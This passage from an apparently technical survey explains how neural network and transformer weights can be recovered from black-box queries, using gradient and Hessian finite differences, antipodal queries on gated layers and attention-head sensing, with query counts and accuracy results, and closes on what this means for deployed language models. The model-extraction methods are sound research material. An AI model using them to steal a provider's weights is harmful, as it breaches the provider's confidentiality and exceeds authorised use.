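Suppose a neuron has d = 1,000 inputs and only s = 10 nonzero weights. Its gradient is always a multiple of its weight vector w, so it has the same ten nonzero positions. The learner queries one point x, and then x + εp for m random directions p whose entries all have the same size but random signs. By sparse recovery theory, m must be a constant times s log(d/s), and s log(d/s) is about 46 here. If the constant were 3, the learner would need about 140 queries, whereas measuring every partial derivative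 separately takes 1,001. The learner recovers w only up to a scale factor, because the slope of φ at w^T x multiplies all the measurements from this point.

*Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) extended this idea to k neurons. The algorithm draws n random points on the unit sphere and, at each point, measures the gradient along the same m random directions. It reconstructs each gradient by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries, then finds the k main directions of all the gradients together with a singular value decomposition. This takes n(m + 1) queries.

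The weights need not be exactly sparse. It is enough that they are compressible, meaning that a few large entries account for most of the vector's length. Formally, the sum of |w_i|^q over the entries of each row of A must stay below a fixed bound for some q between 0 and 1. For one neuron, the error in each reconstructed gradient is at most a constant times

(log(d/m)/m)^(1/q − 1/2) + ε/√m.

The first term comes from the small weights that sparse recovery misses, and the second from the finite differences.

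Fornasier and colleagues also require g to have bounded first and second derivatives, and the gradients of f to vary enough to reveal all k directions. The second requirement is that the k-th singular value of the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)^T over the unit sphere be at least some α > 0. To show why smoothness alone isn't enough, they consider f(x) = g(a^T x), where a is a secret unit vector and g(y) is 8(y − 1/2)^3 for y above 1/2 and zero otherwise. On the unit sphere, f is zero except on a cap around a. For d = 1,000, the cap covers less than 10^(−54) of the sphere, so random queries will almost certainly return only zeros. They conclude that any algorithm relying only on this structure and smoothness needs exponentially many queries.

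They tested a variant of the method on a function of 1,000 variables that depends on only two of them. The goal was only to identify those two variables, which is easier than finding weights. They used up to 60 points and 200 directions, or 12,060 queries, and a step of 0.1, which multiplies output noise by about ten. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the success rate was almost the same as without noise, and it fell gradually as the noise increased.

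### When the weights are not sparse

A trained neuron usually has few weights that are exactly zero, and its weights may not be compressible either. The 2010 paper suggested reconstructing X by nuclear norm minimisation instead, but left the analysis for later. *Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods* (Tyagi and Cevher, 2013) provided that analysis and dropped the assumption of compressible weights.

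They use a separate random direction at each of the n points and add up the n finite differences. The sum is the inner product of X with a full matrix of random signs. Such measurements satisfy RIP, so m of them determine X when m is at least of order k(d + n). The solver minimises the nuclear norm while allowing for finite-difference error. Each measurement takes one new query per point, so the total, including one query at each of the n points themselves, is again n(m + 1).

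This reduces the number of measurements but not the number of queries. X has dn entries, and the learner can read each one from a finite difference along e_i, which takes n(d + 1) queries in total. The low-rank method needs more because m must be larger than d. Tyagi and Cevher tested it on one sigmoid neuron with n = 20 points and up to 3,000 inputs. They needed about 1.45d measurements to find a direction whose inner product with the true one was at least 0.99. At d = 3,000, that takes about 87,000 queries, while measuring all 20 gradients entry by entry takes 60,020. With exact outputs, a single gradient would have been enough, which takes 3,001 queries.

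Low rank helps little here. A k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space has k(d − k) degrees of freedom, only k² fewer than the kd numbers in k gradients. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the counts are 4,975 and 5,000. In another test, with noise on 1% of the measurements, Tyagi and Cevher measured individual finite differences and had to measure around 90% of the entries of X to fill in the rest by low-rank recovery. Low rank helps more with the score matrix of an attention head, whose d columns span only r dimensions.

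The number of points depends on α, which can be small. If w is a unit vector and x is a random point on the unit sphere, w^T x is typically only about 1/√d, so the learner observes each neuron only at inputs near zero. The gradients are then almost the same at every point, and the differences between them, which reveal the remaining directions, are about 1/√d in size. α measures squared lengths, so it falls in proportion to 1/d. Tyagi and Cevher prove this rate under conditions on g near zero, and their query count becomes of order k^3 d^2 (log k)^2. A learner who may send larger inputs can avoid the problem by drawing the points from a larger sphere, as the 2010 paper suggests.

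Tyagi and Cevher's guarantee also requires a step of at most order √α/d, although 0.001 worked in their simulations. A small step makes noise a serious problem. With n = 20 and a step of ε = 0.001, their measurements multiply its standard deviation by about 6,300. Their main noise test used a larger step of 0.1, and the noise still had a standard deviation of only 0.01/d^(3/2), which is less than 0.00001 at d = 120.

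### What first derivatives leave open

Gradients reveal the span of the weight vectors but not the vectors themselves. For example, let

f(x) = exp(x_1) + exp(x_1 + x_2),

where x has three entries. The two neurons have weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and an exponential activation function keeps the numbers simple. The gradient is (2, 1, 0) at the origin and (3, 2, 0) at (0, log 2, 0). From these, the learner can conclude that the weight vectors lie in the plane where the third entry is zero. But neither gradient is a weight vector, and any two independent vectors in that plane would fit equally well with a suitable g. Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral prove that, for A with orthonormal rows, f determines A only up to a rotation.

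Knowing the span can be enough for someone who only wants a working copy. The learner can restrict its queries to that k-dimensional space and learn g on a grid. With 20 grid points per axis, this takes 8,000 queries for k = 3 but about 10^13 for k = 10.

First derivatives usually reveal even less about the feedforward layers of transformers, because these layers tend to have more neurons than inputs. The largest blocks that Zheng and colleagues tested have d = 256 and 1,024 hidden neurons. With that many neurons, the weight vectors normally span the whole space, so the learner gains nothing from knowing their span.

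### Separating the neurons with second derivatives

The second derivatives of f form a symmetric d by d matrix, the Hessian. For a layer with a smooth activation function, it equals

∇²f(x) = u_1 φ''(w_1^T x) w_1 w_1^T + ... + u_k φ''(w_k^T x) w_k w_k^T.

The matrices w_i w_i^T have rank one and don't depend on x, so moving to another point changes only their coefficients. All the Hessians therefore lie in the span of the same k matrices. Normally, the only rank-one matrices in that span are multiples of w_1 w_1^T, ..., w_k w_k^T, so a learner who finds the rank-one matrices has found the individual neurons.

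In the example, leaving out the unused third input, the Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) at the origin, and rows (3, 2) and (2, 2) at (0, log 2). Subtracting t times the first matrix from the second gives a matrix with determinant (2 − t)(1 − t), which has rank one only for t = 1 and t = 2. For t = 1, both rows are (1, 1), so one weight vector is a multiple of (1, 1). For t = 2, the rows are (−1, 0) and (0, 0), so the other is a multiple of (1, 0). A single Hessian would not have been enough, because its eigenvectors are orthogonal and these weight vectors are not.

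The Hessians must also change from point to point. If φ(t) = t^2, the Hessian is the same everywhere, and no method can separate the neurons. For instance, x_1^2 + x_2^2 is the same function as (x_1 + x_2)^2/2 + (x_1 − x_2)^2/2, although the weight vectors are different.

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, turned this into an algorithm for networks with at most d neurons and linearly independent weight vectors:

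1. Measure the gradients at n random points, entry by entry, and compute their span. From then on, send only inputs from this k-dimensional space.
2. Measure the Hessians at n random points in the smaller space. Each second derivative comes from four outputs: f(x + εe_i + εe_j) − f(x + εe_i) − f(x + εe_j) + f(x), divided by ε^2.
3. Compute the span of the Hessians, and search it for matrices of length 1 with the largest possible top singular value. This value is 1 for a rank-one matrix and less for any other.
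4. Use the weight vectors to estimate each neuron's response.

The search in step 3 is not convex, so it could in principle stop at a wrong answer. Fornasier and colleagues prove that every local maximum is close to one of the matrices w_i w_i^T if the weight vectors are nearly orthonormal. If they are not, the learner looks in the span for a matrix G with only positive eigenvalues. Multiplying the weight vectors by G^(−1/2) makes them orthogonal, and the learner can undo this change of coordinates afterwards. Earlier work had assumed that separating non-orthogonal neurons required third derivatives, which need more queries and are more sensitive to errors.

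The total is n(d + 1) + n(k + 1)(k + 2)/2 queries. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 1,067 queries per point, compared with 501,501 for a Hessian in the full space. The bound on the probability of failure requires n to grow slightly faster than k^2. With exact outputs, extra points make success more likely but don't improve the accuracy, which depends on the step size.

Rounding limits how small the step ε can be. Suppose the outputs have errors of up to η and the relevant derivatives of f are about 1. The error of a first derivative is about ε/2 + 2η/ε, which is smallest at ε = 2√η, where it equals 2√η. For a second derivative computed as in step 2, the error is roughly ε + 4η/ε^2, and its minimum is about 3η^(1/3). In double precision, with η = 10^(−16), the minimum errors are about 2 × 10^(−8) for the first derivative and 10^(−5) for the second. In a 16-bit format with η = 0.0005, they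 are about 0.04 and 0.24, and the second-derivative error is too large for the estimate to be of much use.

### Wide and deep networks

Step 1 does not help when there are more neurons than inputs, but the Hessians can still separate the neurons. Symmetric 256 by 256 matrices form a space of dimension 32,896, and the Hessians of a layer with 1,024 neurons span at most 1,024 of those dimensions. The main obstacle is the number of queries. One Hessian takes 33,153 queries, and the learner needs at least 1,024 Hessians to cover the span, so the total is at least about 34 million queries, or about 130 times the number of hidden weights.

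A real feedforward layer returns a vector, which considerably reduces the number of queries needed. Each of the 256 outputs has its own Hessian, which combines the same matrices w_i w_i^T with different coefficients. Four points can then be enough to cover the span of these matrices, using about 133,000 queries.

*Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021) extends the Hessian method to networks with several hidden layers. The Hessian then also contains rank-one matrices for neurons in later layers. Their vectors combine the weights of successive layers with the slopes of the activation functions in between. Because these slopes depend on x, the learner draws all its points close to one fixed point to keep the slopes nearly constant. Fiedler and colleagues prove that their algorithm approximates all the combined vectors using on the order of d^2 queries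 per neuron. They have only heuristic methods for working out which layer each vector belongs to and for finding the remaining scales and biases.

### Gated layers

Many current language models use a different kind of feedforward layer, called a gated linear unit. Each neuron has two weight vectors, g_i and u_i, and multiplies their responses:

f(x) = o_1 φ(g_1^T x) (u_1^T x) + ... + o_k φ(g_k^T x) (u_k^T x).

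Here o_i is the output weight. In the most common variant, SwiGLU, the activation function is SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the layer's first derivatives, in which each neuron contributes a multiple of g_i and a multiple of u_i.

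Differentiating once more shows that neuron i contributes

o_i φ''(g_i^T x) (u_i^T x) g_i g_i^T + o_i φ'(g_i^T x) (g_i u_i^T + u_i g_i^T)

to the Hessian. The span now contains two matrices per neuron instead of one. The second has rank two unless g_i and u_i are parallel, and adding a multiple of g_i g_i^T doesn't lower its rank. Finding rank-one matrices would therefore reveal the direction of each g_i but not u_i. Once the learner also knows the length and sign of every g_i, each output is a linear equation in the products o_i u_i.

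*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, August 2026) describes an attack on gated layers. The attack decomposes the Hessian using φ' and φ'' and compares the outputs at x and −x. An earlier attack by Asselineau and colleagues on smooth activation functions doesn't cover gated layers, because it assumes a linear map followed by an activation function rather than a product of two responses.

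A short calculation shows why opposite inputs are useful. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. Both factors in each neuron are affected when x changes sign, and adding the two outputs gives

f(x) + f(−x) = o_1 (g_1^T x)(u_1^T x) + ... + o_k (g_k^T x)(u_k^T x).

For example, if one neuron has output weight 1, g^T x = 1 and u^T x = 2, its outputs at x and −x are 1.462 and 0.538. Their sum is 2, the product of g^T x and u^T x. The activation function cancels, so the sum is a linear measurement of the matrices g_i u_i^T, weighted by o_i. The measurement is exact at any distance from the origin, so it doesn't need a small step. The same identity holds for GeGLU, the other variant that Shi and Fu tested. The sum alone can't separate the neurons, for the same reason as with φ(t) = t^2, but the difference f(x) − f(−x) still depends on the activation function. The identity requires a layer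 without bias terms, because with them the inputs to φ at x and −x would not differ only in sign.

Shi and Fu ran tests with the architecture of Qwen3's dense models, a Gemma configuration and a checkpoint of the small language model T5-v1.1-small. According to Zheng and colleagues, the learner sees the layer's whole output vector, and the tests covered five number formats, from double precision down to two 16-bit formats. The learner queried the feedforward layer in isolation, whereas in a complete model other layers change its input and output.

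### ReLU layers

The second derivative of a ReLU neuron is zero everywhere except at its kink, and a random point almost never lies on a kink. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the Hessian method therefore fails for ReLU networks. First derivatives still work, even better than for smooth functions, because the network is linear between kinks and a finite difference is exact unless the step crosses a kink.

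As in the method of Milli and colleagues, the jump in the gradient at a kink gives the switching neuron's weight vector up to a factor, so the learner doesn't have to separate that neuron from the others. Once the learner has found the kink, measuring the gradient on both sides takes 2(d + 1) queries. For 1,024 neurons with 256 inputs, this takes about 526,000 queries, not counting those used to find the kinks, compared with 34 million for a smooth layer with a single output.

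The measurement is also more accurate because the learner can use a larger step. If the nearest other kink is 0.01 away, rounding to double precision causes an error of about 2 × 10^(−14) in each derivative, roughly a million times smaller than the error for a smooth function.

The remaining step is to find the kinks, and the guarantees differ mainly in how they handle kinks that lie very close together. Daniely and Granot assume there are none and recover an exact copy, while Chen and colleagues allow them but guarantee only a small average error. Milli and colleagues require linearly independent weight vectors, which excludes layers with more neurons than inputs.

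Even a learner who finds every kink may not be able to tell on which side of it each neuron is active. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing a neuron changes the output only by a linear function, and the changes from several neurons can cancel. For example,

ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) + ReLU(−x_1 − x_2)

remains the same function when all three neurons are reversed. Zheng and colleagues therefore include a condition on the signs among those that make a ReLU layer identifiable. They also require every kink to lie within the range of inputs that can reach the layer. A neuron whose kink lies outside that range is always on or always off, so it contributes either a linear function or nothing, and no query can recover its weights separately.

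## A complete transformer block

In a transformer, the output of the attention heads goes into the feedforward layer, and the learner sees only that layer's output. To measure a^T W b, the learner first has to undo the feedforward layer. One subtraction is enough to do this if the layer uses ReLU and has no bias terms.

### Removing a ReLU layer by subtraction

Bhattamishra and colleagues consider a single head followed by such a layer. The head computes the weighted average of the tokens, p = α_1 x_1 + ... + α_N x_N, and the model returns

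TF(X) = o_1 ReLU(w_1^T p) + ... + o_k ReLU(w_k^T p),

where the weight vectors w_i have absorbed the head's value projection. The learner sends a sequence X, then sends −X, in which every token has the opposite sign. The scores don't change, because (−x_i)^T W (−x_N) = x_i^T W x_N. The attention weights therefore stay the same, and the average changes from p to −p. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for every t, subtracting the two outputs gives

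TF(X) − TF(−X) = p^T v, where v = o_1 w_1 + ... + o_k w_k.

A single head with score matrix W and value vector v would return exactly this number.

For example, let both rows of W be (0.25, 1), and let the layer be ReLU(p_1) + 2 ReLU(p_2), so that v = (1, 2). The learner sends the tokens (2, 0) and (1, −1), which receive attention weights of 0.18243 and 0.81757. Their weighted average is (1.1824, −0.8176), and the model returns 1.1824. For the tokens (−2, 0) and (−1, 1), the weighted average is (−1.1824, 0.8176), and the model returns 1.6351. The difference is −0.4527, which is what the head alone returned for the same probe in the earlier example.

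The single-head methods therefore work as before, with two queries per measurement instead of one. Bhattamishra and colleagues apply this to column-by-column recovery, but it also works for row-and-column reconstruction, which would take 2,072,576 queries at d = 4096 and r = 128. The learner doesn't need to know the feedforward layer to recover W. To copy the whole model, it can query that layer separately with one-token inputs, because a single token always has attention weight one. The subtraction also works for any number of heads. Kim and Kim cover several heads followed by a bias-free ReLU layer.

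The subtraction fails when v = 0. For instance, the layer ReLU(p_1) + ReLU(−p_1) returns |p_1|, which is the same for X and −X, so every difference is zero. The individual outputs may still depend on W. In this example, a learner who sends only tokens with a positive first entry gets p_1 itself as the output and can measure W without subtracting.

Bias terms cause a more common problem. For a neuron that computes ReLU(t + 2), the difference between the outputs at t and −t is 3 − 1 = 2 when t = 1 and 5 − 0 = 5 when t = 3. The difference is no longer proportional to t, so it doesn't reduce to the answer of a single head.

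### What a full block adds

A block in a current language model also contains normalisation layers and residual connections. Zheng and colleagues attack a block with two of each, several attention heads, and either a ReLU layer with biases or a SwiGLU layer without them. The learner knows the architecture but none of the weights. It may send any real vectors up to a given length, and it sees only the output for the last token. The block has no positional encoding, the component that represents each token's position in the sequence.

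The block first normalises each token:

u = x / √(ε + ‖x‖^2/d),

where ε is a small constant that the learner knows. This keeps the length of u below √d. The formula also includes hidden scaling factors, which merge into the neighbouring weight matrices. The heads then work on the normalised tokens. In head h, let p_h be their weighted average and W_h the score matrix. Because the block returns a vector, each head has a value matrix C_h instead of a value vector, and its contribution is C_h p_h. A residual connection adds the last token x_N to the sum of these contributions:

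z = x_N + C_1 p_1 + ... + C_H p_H.

The block normalises z in the same way to get w, applies the feedforward layer G to w, and adds z, giving the output z + G(w).

The first normalisation restricts the learner only slightly. The formula is invertible, so the learner can choose any normalised tokens shorter than √d and calculate which inputs produce them. The learner just can't scale the probes without limit.

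Negating all the tokens still leaves the scores unchanged and turns z into −z, but subtracting the outputs no longer isolates the attention. Even if G is a ReLU layer without biases, the difference is 2z + Bw for some matrix B, and w depends nonlinearly on z. Zheng and colleagues therefore recover the feedforward layer first and then the heads.

### The order of recovery

The recovery begins with the total value map, M = C_1 + ... + C_H. If the last token is zero, all scores are zero whatever the score matrices are, so every token gets the same weight. If such a sequence has N tokens, of which n are copies of a token with normalised form u and the rest are zero, then z = (n/N)Mu.

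With a ReLU layer, the learner varies n. The second normalisation removes most of the difference in length between the resulting vectors, so the feedforward layer receives nearly the same input each time and adds nearly the same vector to the output. The output therefore grows almost linearly with n/N, with slope Mu. In one dimension, if Mu = 2 and the feedforward layer adds 0.7, the outputs at n/N = 1/4 and 1/2 are 1.2 and 1.7, and the slope is 0.5/0.25 = 2. The learner then corrects for the small remaining variation by refitting the same outputs six times.

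With a SwiGLU layer, the learner sends very small single tokens instead. The layer's expansion around zero has no constant or linear term, and taking half the difference between the outputs for x and −x cancels the quadratic term. This leaves x + Mu and an error that shrinks with the cube of the token's length. The tokens have entries of around 10^(−15), which one of the 16-bit formats rounds to zero. For that format, the learner uses larger tokens and dilutes them by placing one, two or three copies in a sequence of 256 tokens that are otherwise zero.

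Once the learner knows M, it can observe the feedforward layer directly. If the input is a single token x, its attention weight is always one, so z = x + Mu. The learner can compute z and w, then subtract z from the output to get G(w).

Rounding in 16-bit formats makes finite differences too inaccurate to use here, so Zheng and colleagues train a network on many pairs of w and G(w). They make it wider than the original layer because training a network of the correct width often stops at a poor solution. For a ReLU layer, they merge fitted neurons that switch at the same place and keep the most important ones. They prove that if the fitted network equals G throughout some region, it must contain every kink that G has there. For a SwiGLU layer, they compute second derivatives from the fitted network's formula, which doesn't magnify rounding errors, and then look for rank-one matrices as in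 the attack on isolated gated layers. Nothing guarantees that training finds a good fit, so this step relies on experimental evidence.

The learner can work backwards from the block's output to z, and from z to the heads' output. One response may not be enough to determine z. For example, in one dimension and without normalisation, a block whose feedforward layer is −3 ReLU(z) returns −2 for both z = 1 and z = −2. The response to the negated sequence distinguishes the two cases, because it is −1 in the first and −4 in the second. The learner therefore sends X and −X and solves both equations together, starting from an input for which it already knows z, such as a sequence of identical tokens. If the jump to the target input is too large for the solver, the learner adds inputs in between. This was never necessary in the experiments with d of at least 64, so each observation of the heads' output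 took two queries.

To separate the heads without finding poles, Zheng and colleagues send a last token q preceded by pairs of tokens placed symmetrically around it along a fixed direction u_0. After subtracting Mq, the heads' output is

ψ(s_1^T q) C_1 u_0 + ... + ψ(s_H^T q) C_H u_0, where s_h = W_h^T u_0

and ψ is a known function that depends only on the spacing of the tokens. This has the same form as a feedforward layer with H neurons. Its first derivatives with respect to q are combinations of H fixed rank-one matrices, and only the coefficients change with q. Comparing the derivatives at several points therefore separates the heads, much as comparing Hessians separates neurons. Second derivatives are unnecessary because the output is a vector. The learner estimates the first derivatives by fitting a polynomial to the outputs.

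This gives C_h u_0 and s_h for each head. The learner can then choose a last token for which the displacement u_0 changes the scores in only one head. It recovers most of that head's value matrix by combining two-token queries so that the other heads' contributions cancel. Repeating this with other directions u_0 recovers the rest.

### One query pair, one measurement of every head

With the value matrices known, the learner can measure all the score matrices at once. It chooses two vectors q and w (w no longer denotes the feedforward input) and sends inputs whose normalised forms are q + 2w, followed by q. This is the earlier probe with a = 2w and b = q.

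1. In head h, the first token's score exceeds the second's by 2t_h, where t_h = w^T W_h q. Its weight is therefore σ(2t_h), which equals (1 + tanh t_h)/2.
2. The weighted average in this head is q + w + tanh(t_h) w.
3. The heads' total output is therefore M(q + w) + tanh(t_1) C_1 w + ... + tanh(t_H) C_H w.
4. The learner knows M and subtracts the first term. What remains is a combination of the known vectors C_1 w, ..., C_H w, and the only unknowns are the H coefficients.
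5. If these vectors are linearly independent, the d entries of the output determine the coefficients. Applying the inverse of tanh to each gives t_1, ..., t_H.

For example, suppose two heads have C_1 w = (2, 1) and C_2 w = (1, 3), and the remaining vector is (1/6, −7/6). The coefficients x and y must satisfy 2x + y = 1/6 and x + 3y = −7/6, so x = 1/3 and y = −1/2. Applying the inverse of tanh gives w^T W_1 q ≈ 0.347 and w^T W_2 q ≈ −0.549.

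With a scalar output, the learner would have only one equation for both coefficients. The vectors C_h w also identify which head each measurement belongs to, so the learner doesn't have to work that out afterwards.

The learner collects these measurements for row-and-column reconstruction. It chooses k orthonormal vectors q_1, ..., q_k for the right-hand side and k orthonormal vectors a_1, ..., a_k for the left. It then makes two sets of measurements:

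- with q = βq_i and w = αe_j, for every i up to k and every j up to d, which gives the columns W_h q_i
- with q = βe_j and w = αa_i, for the same values of i and j, which gives the rows a_i^T W_h.

The factors α and β keep the tokens within the permitted length, which requires β + 2α < √d. The learner divides each result by αβ to undo the scaling.

Let R_h be the d by k matrix of measured columns, L_h the k by d matrix of measured rows, and K_h the k by k matrix with entries a_i^T W_h q_j. The learner can calculate K_h from either of the other two without further queries. Then

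W_h = R_h K_h† L_h,

where K_h† is the pseudoinverse of K_h. The formula is exact if the observations are exact and K_h has the same rank as W_h, by the argument given earlier for a single head. This rank condition must hold for every head, so k must be at least the largest rank of any W_h. As with a single head, random directions satisfy it with probability one if k is at least r.

Each set contains kd pairs of tokens, so the whole step takes at most 2kd evaluations of the attention layer, or 4kd queries to the block. This count doesn't grow with the number of heads, because every evaluation measures all of them. At d = 4096 with 32 heads and k = r = 128, the step would take about 2.1 million queries. Row-and-column reconstruction took 66 to 132 million for a layer of that size when each query returned one number. However, the 2.1 million doesn't include the queries for the value matrices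 and the feedforward layer, and each query now returns 4,096 numbers.

Zheng and colleagues measure extra directions, up to k = 2r, to limit errors, which offsets part of the reduction in evaluations from low rank. Measuring every entry of the score matrices would take d^2 evaluations, and 2kd is smaller only if k is below d/2. Since r = d/H, setting k = 2r gives no reduction with four heads, halves the number of evaluations with eight, and cuts it to an eighth with 32.

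In the final stage, the learner adjusts all the recovered matrices together so that the reconstructed block matches the real block's outputs on a new set of sequences, while keeping the rank of each W_h and C_h at r or below. The earlier steps therefore only need to be accurate enough to provide a good starting point. The published errors for the heads were measured after this refinement, so they don't show how accurate the sensing step is by itself.

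### Queries and numbers

The largest blocks in the experiments have d = 256, eight heads and 1,024 hidden neurons. The table breaks down their queries by stage, using Zheng and colleagues' formulas.

| Stage | ReLU block | SwiGLU block |
|---|---|---|
| Total value map | 6,144 | 32,776 |
| Feedforward layer | 163,840 | 36,864 |
| Separating the heads | 46,096 | 46,096 |
| Value matrices | 74,016 | 74,016 |
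| Score matrices | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Joint refinement | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Total | 368,432 | 268,088 |

The attack needs 0.47 queries per parameter for the ReLU block, which has 788,224 parameters, and 0.26 for the SwiGLU block, which has 1,049,088. The SwiGLU figure rises to 0.32 in the 16-bit format that requires diluted tokens. The smallest blocks, with d = 16, need more than five queries per parameter. The ratio is lower for larger blocks because the number of parameters grows with d^2 and with d times the width of the feedforward layer, while most of the query counts grow only with d or with the width.

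Each answer is a vector of d numbers, because the next block in a model takes a vector as input. At d = 256, the attack therefore receives 68.6 million numbers for the SwiGLU block, about 65 per parameter, and about 120 per parameter for the ReLU block. By the counting argument for exact recovery, around 4,000 queries could in principle supply enough numbers for a million parameters. The attack uses far more, partly because extra observations reduce the effect of rounding.

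### Accuracy of the outputs and of the weights

Zheng and colleagues tested five block sizes, with d from 16 to 256, four or eight heads and 32 to 1,024 hidden neurons. They drew the projection matrices and feedforward weights from normal distributions. Each block computed its outputs entirely in one of four number formats: 64-bit (FP64), 32-bit (FP32) or 16-bit (FP16 or BF16). BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than FP16 but keeps fewer significant digits. They attacked two random blocks for each combination of size, layer type and format, except at d = 256, where they attacked one per combination. All 72 attacks succeeded.

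They measured two kinds of error. The output error compares the copy's outputs with the original's on 256 new sequences of five random tokens. Its largest values across all sizes and both layer types were 2.20 × 10^(−15) in FP64, 5.49 × 10^(−7) in FP32, 1.07 × 10^(−3) in FP16 and 8.16 × 10^(−3) in BF16. The parameter error compares the recovered weights with the true ones, after matching up the heads and neurons and removing the freedom to rescale them. The table gives both errors for the largest ReLU block, each relative to the size of the quantity being compared.

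| Format | Output error | Error in the worst head | Error in the worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.78 × 10^(−15) | 3.19 × 10^(−15) | 1.23 × 10^(−14) |
| FP32 | 4.55 × 10^(−7) | 7.30 × 10^(−7) | 2.73 × 10^(−6) |
| FP16 | 8.14 × 10^(−4) | 1.39 × 10^(−3) | 1.15 × 10^(−2) |
| BF16 | 6.63 × 10^(−3) | 1.11 × 10^(−2) | 3.07 × 10^(−2) |

In every format, the weights of the least accurately recovered neuron had a larger error than the outputs. The gap was widest in the smallest ReLU blocks in BF16, where that neuron was off by 8.9% and the outputs by 0.5%. A single neuron contributes only part of the output, and one that rarely switches on or off in the sampled range gives the learner little to check. Such an error matters mainly to researchers who want to know what that neuron computes.

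The output errors are close to the limit set by the number formats. Rounding a number to BF16 can change it by up to 0.4%, and the largest output error in that format is about twice that. The ratio is also about two in FP16, about nine in FP32 and about 20 in FP64. Part of the output error arises because the original rounds its intermediate results and the copy, which runs in FP64, doesn't reproduce that rounding.

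These results are much better than Kim and Kim's with double-precision answers, but Kim and Kim's learner received only one number per query and had no vectors to tell the heads apart. Both experiments used random weights. In a trained block, two heads might map a token to nearly parallel vectors, which would make step 5 of the sensing procedure inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues leave trained models, positional encodings and stacks of several blocks for future work.

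### Several layers at once

Lin, Ma and colleagues attacked stacks of blocks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* (November 2026). According to Zheng and colleagues, the attacked models contain normalisation, residual connections, SwiGLU layers without biases, and rotary positional encodings. These encodings, which the learner knows in advance, rotate the vectors used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on each token's position. The method separates the layers by scaling the inputs, then uses the coefficients of the response to reconstruct how the layers interact.

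This covers more of a real model's architecture than an attack on one block, but the learner also receives the final internal vector for every token in the sequence, while the single-block attack provides only the last token's vector. In a causal model, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the extra vectors would add little information, since the learner could get them by sending shorter sequences, though with more queries. In either case, the learner needs the internal vectors themselves, not the text the model produces.

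The experiments also used 128-bit arithmetic to run the models and compute finite differences. This keeps about 34 significant digits. By the estimate given earlier, errors of 10^(−34) in the outputs allow second derivatives to be accurate to about 10^(−11), compared with 10^(−5) in double precision. The models were small and synthetic. Lin and colleagues recovered several layers, but from much more precise answers than those used by Zheng and colleagues, who recovered one layer from answers as coarse as those that models compute in practice.

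## What the results mean for deployed language models

The recovery theorems describe a learner who sends any real vectors to an attention head and reads back a precise number. Users of a commercial language model instead send text through dozens of stacked layers and get text back, sometimes with a few log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to particular tokens).

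### Text instead of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. The sum of two embeddings a and b is normally not an embedding, so a user who types text can't send the probe a + b followed by b.

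For a single head whose embeddings are known, token queries can still determine W. Token u followed by token x measures (u − x)^T W x, and d + 1 tokens in general position give enough of these measurements. In the earlier example, a learner limited to the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) could not tell whether both rows of W were (0.25, 1) or (0.25, 6). Adding the token (1, 1) resolves the ambiguity. When (0, 1) is the last token, putting (1, 0) first gives W_12 − W_22 = 0 and putting (1, 1) first gives W_12 = 1, so W_22 is also 1.

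A provider normally keeps the embeddings secret too, which makes W unidentifiable. For any invertible matrix A, multiplying every embedding by A while replacing W with (A^{-1})^T W A^{-1} and v with (A^{-1})^T v leaves every output unchanged. The learner also can't scale a token's embedding, which was the main way to control saturation and rounding errors. Finite differences also fail because they need two nearly equal inputs.

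Depth also makes recovery harder. Heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, and the learner sees the heads' outputs only after all the following layers have transformed them. Each answer also carries little information compared with the size of the model. By the earlier counting argument, exact recovery of a model with 7 billion identifiable real weights takes at least 7 billion answers if each answer is one number.

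### Position encodings

Most of the attacks described so far assume that a token's score doesn't depend on its position. Rotary position encoding, a widely used method that Lin and colleagues' multilayer attack can handle, changes this. Before computing a score, the head splits the r coordinates of the key K x_i and the query Q x_N into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let R(n) be the rotation for position n. *RUBATO* (2026) gives the identity R(m)^T R(n) = R(n − m), which makes the score depend only on the distance between the two tokens:

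s_i = x_i^T K^T R(N − i) Q x_N.

The head therefore has a separate score matrix W_n = K^T R(n) Q for each distance n. Each has rank at most r, because K^T has only r columns.

The standard two-token probe now gives a different result. The first token's score uses W_1 and the last token's score uses W_0, so their difference is

a^T W_1 b + b^T (W_1 − W_0) b.

For example, let d = r = 2, let K and Q be the identity matrix, and let R(1) be a rotation by one radian. With a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0), the first term is 0.84 and the second is −0.46. A learner who ignores the encoding would record 0.38 instead of 0.84.

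If the learner can still send any vector, it can solve the problem with a zero token. A zero token has score 0 and adds nothing to the output, so sending it before b reveals b^T W_0 b. Sending a before b gives a^T W_1 b − b^T W_0 b, and the learner adds back the known term to get a^T W_1 b. The sequence a, 0, b gives a^T W_2 b in a similar way. This correction and the query count below follow from the score formula and are not a published attack.

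Two of these matrices determine all the others. If K and Q have full rank, W_2 W_1† equals K^T R(1) (K^T)†. Its eigenvectors give the directions that rotate at each speed, which fixes K and Q up to changes that leave every W_n the same. W_1 and W_2 also share their row and column spaces, so a learner who knows W_1 needs only r^2 more measurements to find W_2. For a single head with vector inputs, at d = 4096 and r = 128, rotary encoding therefore adds only about 20,000 queries, or 2%, to the million or so that row-and-column reconstruction already takes.

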